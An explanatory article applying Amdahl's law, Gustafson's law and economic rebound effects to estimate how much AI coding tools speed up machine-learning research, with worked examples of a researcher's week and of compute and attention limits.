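# Gustafson's law and rebound effects in AI-assisted research: when faster tools enlarge the workload

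## Background: research time, faster tools and Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law are formulas from computer engineering for the gain from speeding up part of a job. Amdahl's law holds the job fixed and gives the time saved, while Gustafson's law holds the working time fixed and lets the job grow to fill it. Both come from debates about computers with many processors, but the arithmetic applies equally well to people who get a better tool. Writers on AI now apply it to AI research, where AI has made programming faster. Amdahl's law describes researchers who respond by finishing early. If they run more experiments instead, part of the expected time saving disappears, which economists call a rebound effect.

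### A machine-learning researcher's week

Machine learning programs acquire their abilities from data rather than from hand-written rules. Research in the field is mostly experimental, because researchers can seldom predict from theory whether a change to a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) will improve it, so they make the change and test it. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers about their daily work for *Automation of AI R&D*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI. They described a repeating loop of forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it and analysing the results.

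A researcher might want to know whether "sparse attention" would make a model cheaper to run. Attention is the component through which a language model relates each word of a text to the others. The sparse kind compares each word with only a selection of the rest, which saves computation but may reduce quality. The researcher begins the week by deciding whether the idea is worth testing, on which model, and what result would count as success. Then the researcher writes the code to swap the new component into an existing program, and the first version rarely works. One of Owen's interviewees estimated about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method. Next, the researcher trains the models on processors that many colleagues share. Another interviewee kept a spreadsheet of jobs and studied the manual for the software that schedules them. When the runs finish, the researcher has to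 read the results, work out whether sparse attention or a bug caused the difference, and decide what to try next. An odd result can also lead to a smaller investigation within the larger one, with its own hypothesis and experiment.

Six of the eight people interviewed stressed how much depends on planning and hypotheses, yet by their descriptions these take little time, while all eight described engineering and debugging as slow. The shorter account of the same interviews, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), reports that one had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention alone. Eight interviews are a weak basis for numerical estimates, and the job is more varied than a four-step loop. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks, some as narrow as watching a training run and restoring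 it when something goes wrong.

An experiment here is a run or group of runs that a researcher sets up to answer a question. A *sweep* is a set of training runs that differ only in chosen settings, used to find the best one. Researchers often sweep the learning rate, which governs how far a model's internal numbers move at each training step. Trying five learning rates with each of four batch sizes (the amount of data per step) takes twenty runs. An *ablation* removes or changes one component of a system to see what that component contributes. If the researcher had introduced sparse attention together with a new mix of training data, and the model improved, an ablation would mean retraining without one of the two changes. Sweeps and ablations have no natural end, because there is always another learning rate to try or another component that nobody has tested by itself.

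But every run occupies processors. *Experiment compute* is the computing power available for research runs, as distinct from final training runs and serving users. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, sketch a typical month at a leading AI company. One large training run uses most of the computing power, and several teams share the rest. Each team does one small training run a week, and even smaller runs in between to test and debug its code. While one team writes code, the processors run other teams' experiments. If that picture is right, a researcher who codes faster has no idle processors to use, so any extra runs must either be small or displace someone else's. Similarly, Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports that when AI researchers were asked about a scenario in which AI does the research labour, most named the running time of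 experiments as the main constraint on faster progress.

Suppose a new tool cuts the time that experiment code takes. The researcher can finish the same work sooner. They can also do more work of the same kind, such as a finer sweep or ablations they would otherwise have skipped, or attempt a larger project that nobody would have started when the code took longer. A real week will probably mix all three. Only finishing the same work sooner is a speedup in the everyday sense, and that is the speedup Amdahl's law measures.

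### Amdahl's law

In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, a 1967 conference paper, the IBM engineer Gene Amdahl answered the claim that single computers had reached their limits and that progress would have to come from linking many processors. He pointed to the housekeeping that programs do to manage their data, which accounted for 40% of the instructions executed in production runs, a share that had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping also seemed to be sequential, with each step waiting for the one before, so additional processors could not speed it up. Amdahl allowed that a special-purpose machine might halve the share, but he thought a reduction to a third was highly improbable. Halving it would leave 20% of the work at the old speed, which limits the whole job to going five times faster. Reducing it to a third would leave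 about 13%, which raises the limit to a little over seven times. Amdahl concluded that housekeeping alone would limit the gain to between five and seven times, however many processors the builders added.

Amdahl argued in percentages, and Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, wrote the law as a formula for the speedup, 1 / (s + p/N), where s is the fraction of the work that must run in sequence, p is the rest and N is the number of processors. As N grows, p/N approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/s.

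The same reasoning carries over to a person with a better tool. Let b be the share of working time that goes on the task the tool accelerates, and let g be the factor by which it accelerates that task. Call the old working time 1. The unaffected work still takes 1 − b, and the accelerated work now takes b/g. The speedup is the old time divided by the new:

**speedup = 1 / ((1 − b) + b/g)**

Suppose the researcher works 40 hours a week. Writing and debugging experiment code takes 20 hours, and everything else (choosing questions, launching runs, reading results, deciding what comes next) takes the other 20. If a new tool makes the coding 4 times faster, coding takes 5 hours and the same week's work takes 25 hours in total. The speedup is 40/25, or 1.6, which matches the formula with b = 0.5 and g = 4. Even if a better tool cut coding time to zero, the other work would still take 20 hours,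 so the speedup could not exceed 2.

| Speed of coding (g) | Hours on code | Hours for the whole list | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no tool) | 20 | 40 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 5 | 25 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2 | 22 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 20.2 | 1.98 |
| Without limit | 0 | 20 | 2 |

If coding takes 20 of 40 working hours, doubling coding speed saves 10 hours, and doubling it again saves 5. Coding then takes a fifth of the remaining time, so even a tool that wrote code instantly could save only 5 more hours. The overall speedup can never exceed 2. HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), a column on computer performance, gives the same limit for a program that runs half in sequence, whatever resources go into the other half.

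The even split between code and other work is a round number for illustration, though not an absurd one. Owen's two most optimistic interviewees expected AI agents to implement experiments from plain descriptions within five years, and their accounts of how they spent their time suggested that this could automate half or more of their current work. Interviewees' estimates varied widely, however. Asked about an AI that could carry out well-defined experiments like the sparse-attention one, one researcher told Owen that it would automate 60% of their time, while another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". With b at 0.6, a fourfold tool gives a speedup of about 1.8, and the ceiling is 2.5. If the tool saves only three days in three months, b is about 0.05, and even a perfect tool can't make the researcher more than about 5% faster. The speedup therefore depends heavily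 on b, which these interviews did not measure. Owen proposed measuring the time spent on each task as the next step.

The value of g must also include the time people spend checking the tool's output. All four interviewees who discussed reliability said that they would have to inspect an unreliable AI's work, and that slow inspection might cancel the benefit. If the fourfold tool in the example required five hours of reading and correcting its output, the list would take 30 hours rather than 25, and the speedup would fall from 1.6 to 1.33. One interviewee doubted that the two halves of the week were separable, because researchers come to understand the problem, and later the results, partly by writing the code themselves.

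The 25 hours are a person's working time, not calendar time. A week-long training run still takes a week, so a project that spends most of its time waiting for runs may finish hardly any sooner.

All of these calculations assume a *fixed workload*, meaning that the list of tasks stays the same when the tool gets faster. WikiChip's *Amdahl's Law* defines the law as an upper bound on the improvement for a fixed workload. In the example, the researcher finishes in 25 hours a list that used to take 40, and adds nothing to it. Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more powerful machines rarely keep their workload fixed. If researchers don't either, the speedup of 1.6 is correct only for their old task list.

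### Amdahl's law in the dispute over AI 2027

People who doubt that AI will speed up AI research very much often follow Amdahl's reasoning that the parts of the work that resist automation limit the overall speedup. The forum post *AIs will greatly change research engineering within AI* makes a moderate version of this argument. It estimates that doubling engineering speed would make overall AI progress only about 1.2 times faster, and quadrupling it about 1.5 times faster. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only one kind of research labour, labour is of little use without compute for experiments, and a good part of AI progress comes from larger training runs rather than software research.

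The sharpest exchange was about AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* supplies the scenario's speed estimates, which rise from a fivefold speedup in software progress, once AI can do all the coding, to a 2,000-fold speedup. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already faced the obvious objection that if some task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, research cannot go more than ten times faster. They replied by imagining an AI that is useless at implementing experiments but superb at choosing them. If implementation took half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to a factor of 2, but progress could still more than double because each experiment would be worth more.

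*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critical essay, argues that this is too simple. Building an AI model includes collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and better choices in one activity will not make up for slowness in all the others. In the discussion below the essay, the critic gave an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If an AI gives little help with ten of them, which together make up at least 1% of the work, progress can accelerate at most 100 times. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt answered that the scenario defines its milestones by the AI's weakest skill, so an AI counts as a superhuman researcher only when it beats people at whatever task would otherwise hold up progress. The critic accepted this and, in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would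 limit progress after each milestone, but still had doubts about how long such an AI would take to build and whether a fairly static supply of computing power and data would permit such speeds.

Nobody in this exchange disputed the arithmetic. Greenblatt's answer depends on AI speeding up every task. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that researchers would spend their time differently, both in their reply and in their estimate for the first milestone, where AI does the coding and people still choose most of the experiments. For that milestone, they suppose that coding becomes about 100 times faster, which would give a speedup of 1.98 in the 40-hour week above. They arrive at 5 by supposing that a company would also concentrate its processors on its most urgent project, run smaller experiments where it could, waste fewer runs on bugs, and design experiments that test more variables at once. They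 call the figure a guess. Most of it comes from researchers doing a different set of tasks.

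## Gustafson's law and the conditions it needs

Gustafson's objection to Amdahl's law came from simulations that he and his colleagues ran at Sandia National Laboratories on a machine with 1,024 processors. Many people doubted that such machines were worth building. If a program spends 1% of its running time on sequential work, Amdahl's law limits 1,024 processors to about 91 times the speed of one, and people often claimed that real scientific programs spent several percent.

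### The Sandia results

Gustafson reported speedups of 1,021 for calculating the stress in a beam, 1,020 for simulating waves striking a barrier and 1,016 for simulating an unstable fluid flow. The programs spent 0.4 to 0.8% of their time on sequential work. For those fractions, Amdahl's formula gives speedups between about 110 and 200.

Gustafson's explanation was that almost nobody outside academic studies runs the same problem on a bigger machine. An engineer simulating a wave can choose the fineness of the grid, the number of time steps and the complexity of the method. With more processors, the engineer picks a finer grid and adjusts the settings until the run takes as long as they are willing to wait. Nearly all the extra work is in the parallel part of the program, because loading the program and reading its input take about the same time for a fine grid as for a coarse one.

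Gustafson, Montry and Benner (1988), in *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube*, point out that a job which takes one processor two minutes would take 1,024 processors about an eighth of a second. But just loading all the processors, doing one operation and returning the result took about two seconds, so nobody would use the machine for a job that small.

They measured the speedup both ways. In the wave simulation, a grid of 192 by 192 points took one processor 12,780 seconds (about three and a half hours) and the full machine 20 seconds. Then they gave each processor its own piece of 192 by 192 points, which made a grid of 6,144 by 6,144. That run took 12,824 seconds, about as long as the small grid took on one processor.

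| Simulation | Speedup on the same problem | Speedup on the enlarged problem | Estimated time for the enlarged problem on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 637 | 1,020 | 5 months |
| Fluid flow | 519 | 1,009 | 3.6 years |
| Beam | 502 | 1,019 | about 20 years |

The speedups on the enlarged problems differ slightly from those in Gustafson's note. The speedups in the column for the same problem are more surprising, because they are more than double the minimum of 200 that Alan Karp had in 1985 challenged computer scientists to show on a real scientific application. The Sandia team had programmed so carefully that the serial fraction of the original problems was only 0.06 to 0.1%. Enlarging the problems raised the speedup by a factor of between 1.6 and 2. So the results support Gustafson's point about problem size, but most of the gap between the sceptics' forecasts and the measured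 speedups came from serial fractions far smaller than the sceptics had supposed.

### Scaled speedup

Gustafson credits the alternative formula to a colleague, Edwin Barsis. Let a run on N processors take one unit of time. Call the share that goes on serial work s′ and the share that goes on parallel work p′, so that the two add up to 1. A single processor would need the same time s′ for the serial work, but N times as long for the parallel work, which makes p′N. *Scaled speedup* is the time that the enlarged job would have taken on the old machine, divided by the time it takes on the new one:

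**scaled speedup = (s′ + p′N) / (s′ + p′) = s′ + p′N = N + (1 − N)s′**

With 1,024 processors, the speedup is 1,020 when s′ is 0.4% and 1,016 when it is 0.8%. The speedup falls linearly as s′ rises, by about 10 for each percentage point of serial time. In Amdahl's formula, going from no serial work to 1% lowers the speedup from 1,024 to 91.

The single-processor run used as the baseline never took place, because each of Sandia's processors had only 512 kilobytes of memory and the enlarged wave problem needed 340 megabytes for its data alone. Gustafson and colleagues instead inferred its duration from what the processors did during the large run. In their example, a job lasts 10,000 seconds, and the average processor spends 40 of them on work that a lone processor would not have to do, such as exchanging messages. The processors are therefore 99.6% efficient, so the speedup is 99.6% of 1,024,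 or about 1,020. The five months, 3.6 years and 20 years in the table are extrapolated in the same way, for an imaginary processor identical to the real ones except that it has quick access to half a gigabyte of memory.

That is a reasonable way to assess a machine, but the size of the speedup then depends on an estimate of how long a job would have taken under conditions in which nobody would have attempted it. Asking a researcher how long this week's work would have taken without AI requires the same kind of estimate.

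### One law, two serial fractions

Gustafson presented his results as evidence that Amdahl's assumptions did not suit the new machines. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, replied that the two laws are one law written in two ways. Amdahl's s is a share of the time one processor would take, while Gustafson's s′ is a share of the time the parallel machine takes. Shi complained that many people had treated these as the same number.

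His example is a job that takes ten seconds on ten processors, of which six go on serial work and four on parallel work. One processor would need 6 + 40 = 46 seconds, so the speedup is 4.6, which is what Gustafson's formula gives. Someone who puts the 60% into Amdahl's formula gets 1.6. But 60% is the wrong input. On one processor the serial work would take 6 seconds out of 46, or 13%, and with 13% Amdahl's formula gives 4.6 as well. In general:

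**s = s′ / (s′ + (1 − s′)N)**

Converted in this way, Sandia's 0.4 to 0.8% become 0.0004 to 0.0008%, and Amdahl's formula returns speedups of 1,020 to 1,016.

Shi accused Gustafson of making the same mistake. The charge is fair for the short note, where Gustafson compared his fractions with Amdahl's curve without converting them. The longer paper converts them. For the wave simulation, Gustafson and colleagues give an s′ of 0.0034 and a corresponding s of about three parts per million, or 44 seconds of overhead in a five-month run.

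*Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026), a paper on computer hardware design, restates the equivalence by writing Gustafson's formula in Amdahl's form, with a parallel share that rises as processors are added. Since the formulas are equivalent, the choice between them depends on what people do with a larger machine, which is an empirical question. Amdahl's is convenient if s stays the same as the machine grows, which happens when people keep solving the same problem. Gustafson's is convenient if s′ stays the same, which happens when they enlarge the parallel part until the run takes as long as it used to.

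Shi also pointed out that both formulas assume the old and new methods take the same number of steps to do the same job. Suppose a program sorts a list by comparing every item with every other. Splitting the list into ten parts cuts the comparisons to about a tenth, not counting the work of merging the parts. Ten processors that each sort one part could appear to be almost a hundred times faster than one processor sorting the whole list. But the single processor could have split the list too. Shi proposed comparing the new machine with the old one running its best program.

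### When memory runs out first

A finer grid takes up more memory as well as more time. Sun and Ni (1992), in *Scalable Problems and Memory-Bounded Speedup*, added a model in which users enlarge the problem until it fills the memory they have. They call the serial work W₁ and the parallel work Wₙ. G is the factor by which the parallel work grows when N processors bring N times the memory:

**speedup = (W₁ + G·Wₙ) / (W₁ + G·Wₙ/N)**

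If G is 1, the problem has not grown, which gives Amdahl's law. If G equals N, the parallel work has grown by the same factor as the machine and takes as long as before, which gives Gustafson's law.

Sun and Ni's main example is multiplying two square tables of numbers. A table n numbers wide has n² entries, so the memory grows with n², but the arithmetic grows with n³. Four processors with four times the memory can hold tables twice as wide, which need eight times the arithmetic, so G is 8 while N is 4. Each processor has twice as much to do as before, and the user waits twice as long. Sun and Ni thought that G would usually exceed N, because in most computations the work grows faster than the data. When G exceeds N, the speedup is higher than Gustafson's.

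The Sandia runs fit this pattern more closely than Gustafson's own account suggests, because enlarging the problems to fill the memory increased the time needed for a complete answer. In the wave simulation, the team used the same number of time steps for both grids. But a finer grid needs shorter steps, and the large grid was 32 times finer in each direction, so the large run covered only a thirty-second of the physical time. Covering the full time would have taken almost five days. The original beam problem had taken a single processor four and a half hours. The enlarged one would have needed more than a week on the whole machine, and the team did not run it to the end.

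Memory can also limit the size of a problem. Sun and Ni consider a machine on which sending data between processors is so slow that each processor keeps its own copy of one of the two tables. The copies use up the additional memory. If both tables have to stay square, G can never exceed about 5.2, however many processors there are. Sun and Ni's general rule is that memory is likely to limit the size of the problem on a large machine when G is below N, and time is likely to limit it when G is above N.

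### A researcher's week with a scaled workload

For a researcher with a coding tool, N becomes g, the factor by which the tool speeds up coding, and p′ becomes the share of the present week spent on code. The researcher in the earlier example divided 40 hours evenly between code and other work, and now has a tool that makes coding 4 times faster. If they still spend 20 hours a week on code, those hours produce what used to take 80. With the 20 hours of other work, the week contains 100 hours of work at the old speed, so the scaled speedup is 100/40, or 2.5. In a *scaled workload* like this one, working time stays the same and the amount of work grows to fill it.

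| Speed of coding (g) | Speedup with a fixed workload | Old hours of work in a 40-hour week with a scaled workload | Scaled speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no tool) | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 60 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 220 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 2,020 | 50.5 |
| Without limit | 2 | Without limit | Without limit |

For the fourfold tool, speedups of 1.6 and 2.5 are both correct. The old task list gets done 1.6 times faster, and the new one would have taken 2.5 times as long with the old tools. Sun and Ni's formula covers the cases in between. If the amount of code grows by half, so that G is 1.5, the work would have taken 20 + 30 = 50 hours with the old tools and now takes 20 + 7.5 = 27.5 hours, a speedup of 1.8.

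Shi's warning about serial fractions applies to surveys of researchers. Someone who already has the tool might truthfully say that half their working time goes on coding. Putting 50% into Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 1.6, but 50% is coding's share of the week with the tool. At the old speed, the same tasks would take 100 hours, 80 of them coding, and putting 80% into the formula gives 2.5. An interviewer therefore needs to know whether an answer about time use describes the week before the tool or the week after it.

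Shi's point about the best old method also applies to AI-assisted research. A researcher with an AI tool may write twenty scripts because each one takes only a few minutes. Without the tool, the same person would probably have written one script with an adjustable setting. Using the time to write all twenty by hand as the baseline would inflate the scaled speedup, just as the wasteful sorting program inflates the speedup of the parallel one.

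The bottom rows of the table are hard to believe. If coding were 100 times faster, a researcher would get through about as much programming each week as used to take a year, but would still choose the questions, launch the runs and read all the results in the same 20 hours as before. Gustafson's law describes a researcher's week only if the work that the tool doesn't speed up stays the same size as the workload grows, and nothing else the work requires runs out.

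### Reading and deciding

At Sandia, the serial work stayed nearly constant because it consisted of tasks like loading a program, and nobody had to inspect each new grid point. Some of a researcher's work is similar, such as a weekly team meeting that takes an hour regardless of how many experiments are running. But somebody has to read each experiment's results and decide what to do about them.

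Suppose the researcher used to run 10 experiments a week, each taking 2 hours of coding and 1 hour of reading and deciding, and spent another 10 hours on meetings, papers and planning. That adds up to the same 40 hours, with 20 on code. If coding becomes 4 times faster, each experiment takes half an hour to code, so the 20 coding hours would be enough for 40 experiments. But the reading and deciding for 40 experiments would take 40 hours, the entire week.

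What the researcher can manage depends on the time for an experiment as a whole. This has fallen from 3 hours to 1.5, and the 30 hours left after the fixed work are enough for 20 experiments. The researcher now spends 10 hours on code, 20 on reading and deciding, and 10 on the fixed work. A tool that made coding 10 times faster would allow 25 experiments. If code were free, each experiment would still need an hour, and 30 would be the most that anyone could fit in. As a formula, with T for working hours, F for fixed hours, c for the old coding time per experiment and a for the attention each experiment needs:

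**experiments per week = (T − F) / (c/g + a)**

As g grows, this approaches (T − F)/a. The attention each experiment needs limits the workload, just as sequential work limits the speedup in Amdahl's law.

The 20 experiments and the fixed work would have taken 70 hours with the old tools, so the scaled speedup is 70/40, or 1.75. That is much closer to Amdahl's 1.6 than to Gustafson's 2.5 because only 10 of the 20 hours outside coding are fixed. The next table varies that number and keeps everything else the same.

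| Hours outside coding that stay fixed | Experiments per week, coding 4 times faster | Old hours for that week's work | Scaled speedup | Scaled speedup if code were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 40 | 100 | 2.5 | Without limit |
| 10 | 20 | 70 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| None | 16 | 64 | 1.6 | 2 |

When none of the other work is fixed, each experiment takes 2 hours of reading and deciding, and the scaled speedup is exactly Amdahl's. This holds for any numbers, because if all the work grows in proportion, a bigger week just contains more of the same experiments, each faster overall by the same factor. Gustafson's law gives a larger speedup than Amdahl's only to the extent that some of the work stays fixed while the rest grows.

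Computer designers ran into the same difficulty when manufacturers began putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. Sun, Chen and Byna, in *Scalable Computing in the Multicore Era*, describe chip makers who cited Amdahl's law as a reason not to build chips with many cores. The cores could share the calculations but not the work of fetching data from memory. Sun and colleagues answered as Gustafson had, with a scaled speedup that rises in a straight line with the number of cores. They stated that this result requires the time spent fetching data to stay fixed as the problem grows, and they conceded that data access was still a technical hurdle. A larger problem usually has more data to fetch, so this condition is hard to meet on chips too.

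Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that nearly all of the attention a researcher gives to a task grows with the workload. He treats a task as a long series of decisions. The AI can make the routine ones without instructions, but a person has to specify the new ones, check the output and correct the errors. If each of these steps takes a fixed amount of effort per decision, doubling the task doubles the human effort. A better AI lowers the effort per decision, but the total still grows in proportion to the task. In Liang's simulations, 30% of the decisions are new, and an ordinary AI requires 0.84 units of human effort per decision. A more accurate AI that corrects most of its own mistakes requires 0.36, so the same person could direct about 2.3 times as much work with it.

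Liang acknowledges that the proportionality follows from his assumptions and isn't a finding. He says it would break down if automatic tests replaced human checking, one general instruction settled many small decisions, or an AI learned what the person wants during the task. He mentions Gustafson's law as the counterpoint to his own argument, since people can use AI to solve more routine problems in the same time, but he thinks they can't use it to explore new territory faster.

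Sweeps fit that description well. When a researcher tries forty learning rates instead of ten, the program plots all the runs on one chart, which takes about as long to read as before. Each added run needs almost no attention, so the Sandia pattern holds. Ablations fit less well, since each one may produce a different surprise. Forty separate ideas would almost certainly take more reading than ten. The same researcher's work may therefore be closer to Gustafson's law at some times and to Amdahl's at others, depending on what kind of experiment they are adding.

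AI-written code can also increase the attention that each experiment needs. *Queue & AI* (2026) models software teams in which AI drafts take little effort to produce but need human review. In the model, reviewers miss some errors, and the faulty work comes back later. The average task takes less time, but more tasks take very long. Suppose that one in four of the researcher's experiments comes back with a hidden bug and needs another hour of attention. The average experiment then takes 1.75 hours instead of 1.5, and the researcher can run about 17 a week instead of 20.

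If AI summaries instead cut reading and deciding from an hour to half an hour, while coding stays 4 times faster than it used to be, the researcher could run 30 experiments, as many as if coding took no time and reading and deciding still took an hour. Once coding is fast, cutting the time spent reading and deciding adds more experiments than speeding up coding further, provided the summaries are good enough that the decisions don't suffer.

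### Compute for the additional experiments

The example so far has assumed enough compute to run every experiment. Suppose instead that the researcher's share of compute is enough for only 15 experiments a week. With coding 4 times faster, 15 experiments take 22.5 hours and the fixed work takes 10. The researcher finishes in 32.5 hours, with 7.5 hours left over.

The researcher cannot use those hours for experiments, however good the tool is. In this example, compute runs out once coding is twice as fast, because 15 experiments at 2 hours each fill the 30 available hours. Further improvements in the tool only free time. If coding took no time, the researcher would still run 15 experiments and have 15 hours left over. The workload is fixed again at a higher level, so Amdahl's law applies to it. This larger workload would have taken 55 hours with the old tools and now takes 32.5, a speedup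 of 1.7.

Compute corresponds to memory in Sun and Ni's model. Each new processor on their machines comes with its own memory, but a coding tool comes with no additional compute. G is therefore likely to be lower than g in AI research, whereas Sun and Ni expected it to be higher than N in most computations.

A single researcher might get round the limit by taking processor time from colleagues, but a whole laboratory can't do that if its processors are already busy. A researcher's report of running many more experiments thanks to AI may therefore be accurate but a poor guide to what would happen across the organisation.

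The limit of 15 can shift, because experiments do not all need the same amount of compute. If the researcher could answer the same questions with runs that use three quarters as much, 20 would fit. The AI researchers in Forethought's interviews expected AI to help in this way, by improving the design of experiments, running them at smaller scales and favouring algorithmic improvements that need no large runs. The researcher could use some of the 7.5 spare hours for such planning. Time saved on coding would then reduce the compute needed, an effect that neither Amdahl's formula nor Gustafson's describes.

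Waiting can waste a gain in speed even when there is enough compute in total. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which concerns AI tools for designing chips, notes that faster generation saves no calendar time if the output would have been ready before the next slot for a review or a shared tool anyway. If the processors are free only on Friday, an experiment coded by Tuesday produces results no sooner than one coded by Thursday. The researcher benefits from finishing early only if they have other useful work to do in the meantime.

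### What scaled speedup leaves out

Scaled speedup counts the hours that the work would have taken with the old tools, but it doesn't measure what the work is worth. Sandia's wave simulation, which had a scaled speedup of 1,020, is an example. Gustafson and colleagues note that the error of their method is roughly proportional to the grid spacing and the length of the time step. A grid 32 times finer in each direction has 1,024 times as many points and about a thirty-second of the error, but it also needs 32 times as many steps to follow the wave for the same length of time. The engineer gets an answer about 32 times more accurate after nearly 33,000 times as much arithmetic. Whether that is a good use of the machine depends on whether the engineer needed the accuracy.

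The same is true of the researcher who goes from 10 experiments a week to 20. With the old tools, the 20 experiments would have taken 70 hours, whether the additional ten settled a question that nobody previously had time to study or repeated the first ten with slightly different settings. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, treats value as a separate measure of speedup. Without the tool, the researcher would hardly have worked 70 hours to get all 20 results. They would have run only the ten experiments that looked most useful.

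## Rebound effects applied to researchers' time

When faster coding shortens each experiment, the number of experiments a researcher adds depends on how much more research they want to do. Amdahl's law assumes they add none, and Gustafson's law assumes they add enough to fill the time saved. Economists have asked the same question about fuel since the 1860s and have measured the answer for some uses.

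### Jevons on coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons expected more efficient engines and furnaces to increase Britain's coal consumption. Many people hoped that efficiency would make the coal last longer, but he called this "wholly a confusion of ideas" and gave the blast furnace as an example. If furnaces need less coal per ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable and attracts new capital. The price of iron falls, people buy more of it, and eventually the greater number of furnaces burns more coal in total than before. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they used per ton of iron to less than a third, yet their total consumption had grown tenfold, so their output must have grown more than thirtyfold.

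Those figures don't show that efficiency caused all of the growth. Jevons quotes a writer on the iron trade who attributed the increase only "in some part" to the more economical smelting method, and demand for iron might have risen a good deal anyway.

Jevons also described uses of coal that did not exist until engines improved. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it. In Jevons's words, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high." Over the following century, engineers got about ten times as much work from the same coal, and it became worthwhile to drain mines, supply towns with water and drive machinery by steam. Similarly, an ablation that would have needed two days of programming takes up none of a researcher's time until a better tool makes it worth attempting.

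Jevons thought the principle held for labour too, and observed that seamstresses had often earned more after the sewing machine arrived. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives two conditions for this. Buyers must want much more of the product when its price falls, and people must still be needed for the tasks the machine can't do. If both hold in AI research, a laboratory whose researchers code faster might hire more of them.

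### Partial rebound and backfire

The modern debate began in 1980, when Daniel Khazzoom drew energy economists' attention to what they now call the direct rebound effect. Someone who buys a more efficient car pays less per kilometre and may drive further, which uses up part of the expected fuel saving. Len Brookes was more concerned with the economy as a whole, where indirect rebounds also occur. For example, the driver might drive no further but spend the money saved on petrol on a flight.

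*The Rebound Effect* (Sorrell, 2007), a report for the UK Energy Research Centre, reviews evidence from more than 500 studies. Economists usually express rebound as a percentage of the expected energy saving. At 20%, people achieve 80% of the saving. At 100% they save nothing, and above 100% they use more energy than before, which economists call backfire. The Khazzoom–Brookes postulate is the claim that, if energy prices stay the same, efficiency gains always raise energy consumption above what it would have been without them.

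Sorrell concluded that nobody had verified the postulate. Seventeen studies of private cars suggested a long-run direct rebound of 10 to 30%. For home heating he thought 30% a reasonable assumption, although the more reliable long-run estimates ran from 1.4 to 60%. Rebounds for the whole economy are harder to measure, so economists mostly model them. In *Understanding Energy Efficiency Rebound*, a Breakthrough Institute interview, Sorrell cites a global model with a total rebound of 52%. The modelers assumed the direct effects and calculated only the indirect ones. Partial rebound is therefore common, but a prediction of backfire has to be justified for the particular technology.

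Sorrell thought backfire was more likely for general-purpose inventions such as the steam engine than for dedicated improvements such as loft insulation. He thought it especially likely when producers adopt a general-purpose invention early in its development. AI coding tools look more like the steam engine in this respect, but the resemblance is weak evidence of how large their rebound effect is.

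Rebound also takes time to develop. A careful study of American drivers by Small and van Dender found a rebound of 4.5% in the short run and 22% in the long run. Researchers may show a similar delay. In the first month with a new tool they might finish early, and only later plan projects that depend on it.

The long dispute about rebound comes partly from professional habit. Sorrell quotes the economists Birol and Keppler, who observed that engineers tend to treat the set of activities as fixed, so that improving one doesn't change the others, while economists expect people to rearrange everything when a price changes. Amdahl's law makes the engineers' assumption by holding the workload fixed.

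### The elasticity of demand for code

The definition of rebound as a formula is:

**rebound = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving)**

In the running example, the tool makes coding four times as fast, so the old task list takes 5 hours a week instead of 20, and the expected saving is 15 hours. If the researcher writes more code than before and spends 10 hours a week coding in total, the actual saving is 10 hours and the rebound is 1 − 10/15, or 33%.

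How much more code the researcher writes depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the amount people want divided by the percentage change in its price, ignoring the minus sign. The price of code here is the working time it takes. Call the elasticity e, and assume that it stays the same however far the price falls. When the price falls to a quarter, the amount of code rises by a factor of 4^e, and each piece takes a quarter of the time it used to:

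**coding hours = 20 × 4^e × 1/4 = 20 × (1/4)^(1 − e)**

| Elasticity (e) | Amount of code, compared with before | Coding hours | Hours saved | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 15 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 33% |
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 1.25 | 5.7 | about 28 | about −8 | about 155% |

An elasticity of 0 gives the fixed workload, and 1 gives the scaled workload. At 1.25, coding backfires, taking about 8 more hours a week than it did before the speedup. The researcher either works a 48-hour week or takes those hours from other work.

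For a tool that speeds up coding by a factor of g, the rebound is (g^e − 1)/(g − 1), where e is the elasticity. When g is only slightly above 1, the rebound is close to e, and energy economists generally use the elasticity to measure it. This approximation fails for large improvements. If e is 0.5, the rebound is 49% for a tool that makes coding 10% faster, 33% for one that makes it four times as fast, and 9% for one that makes it a hundred times as fast. A percentage measured on slightly more efficient cars therefore doesn't apply to a tool that cuts coding time by three quarters, even if drivers and researchers had the same elasticity.

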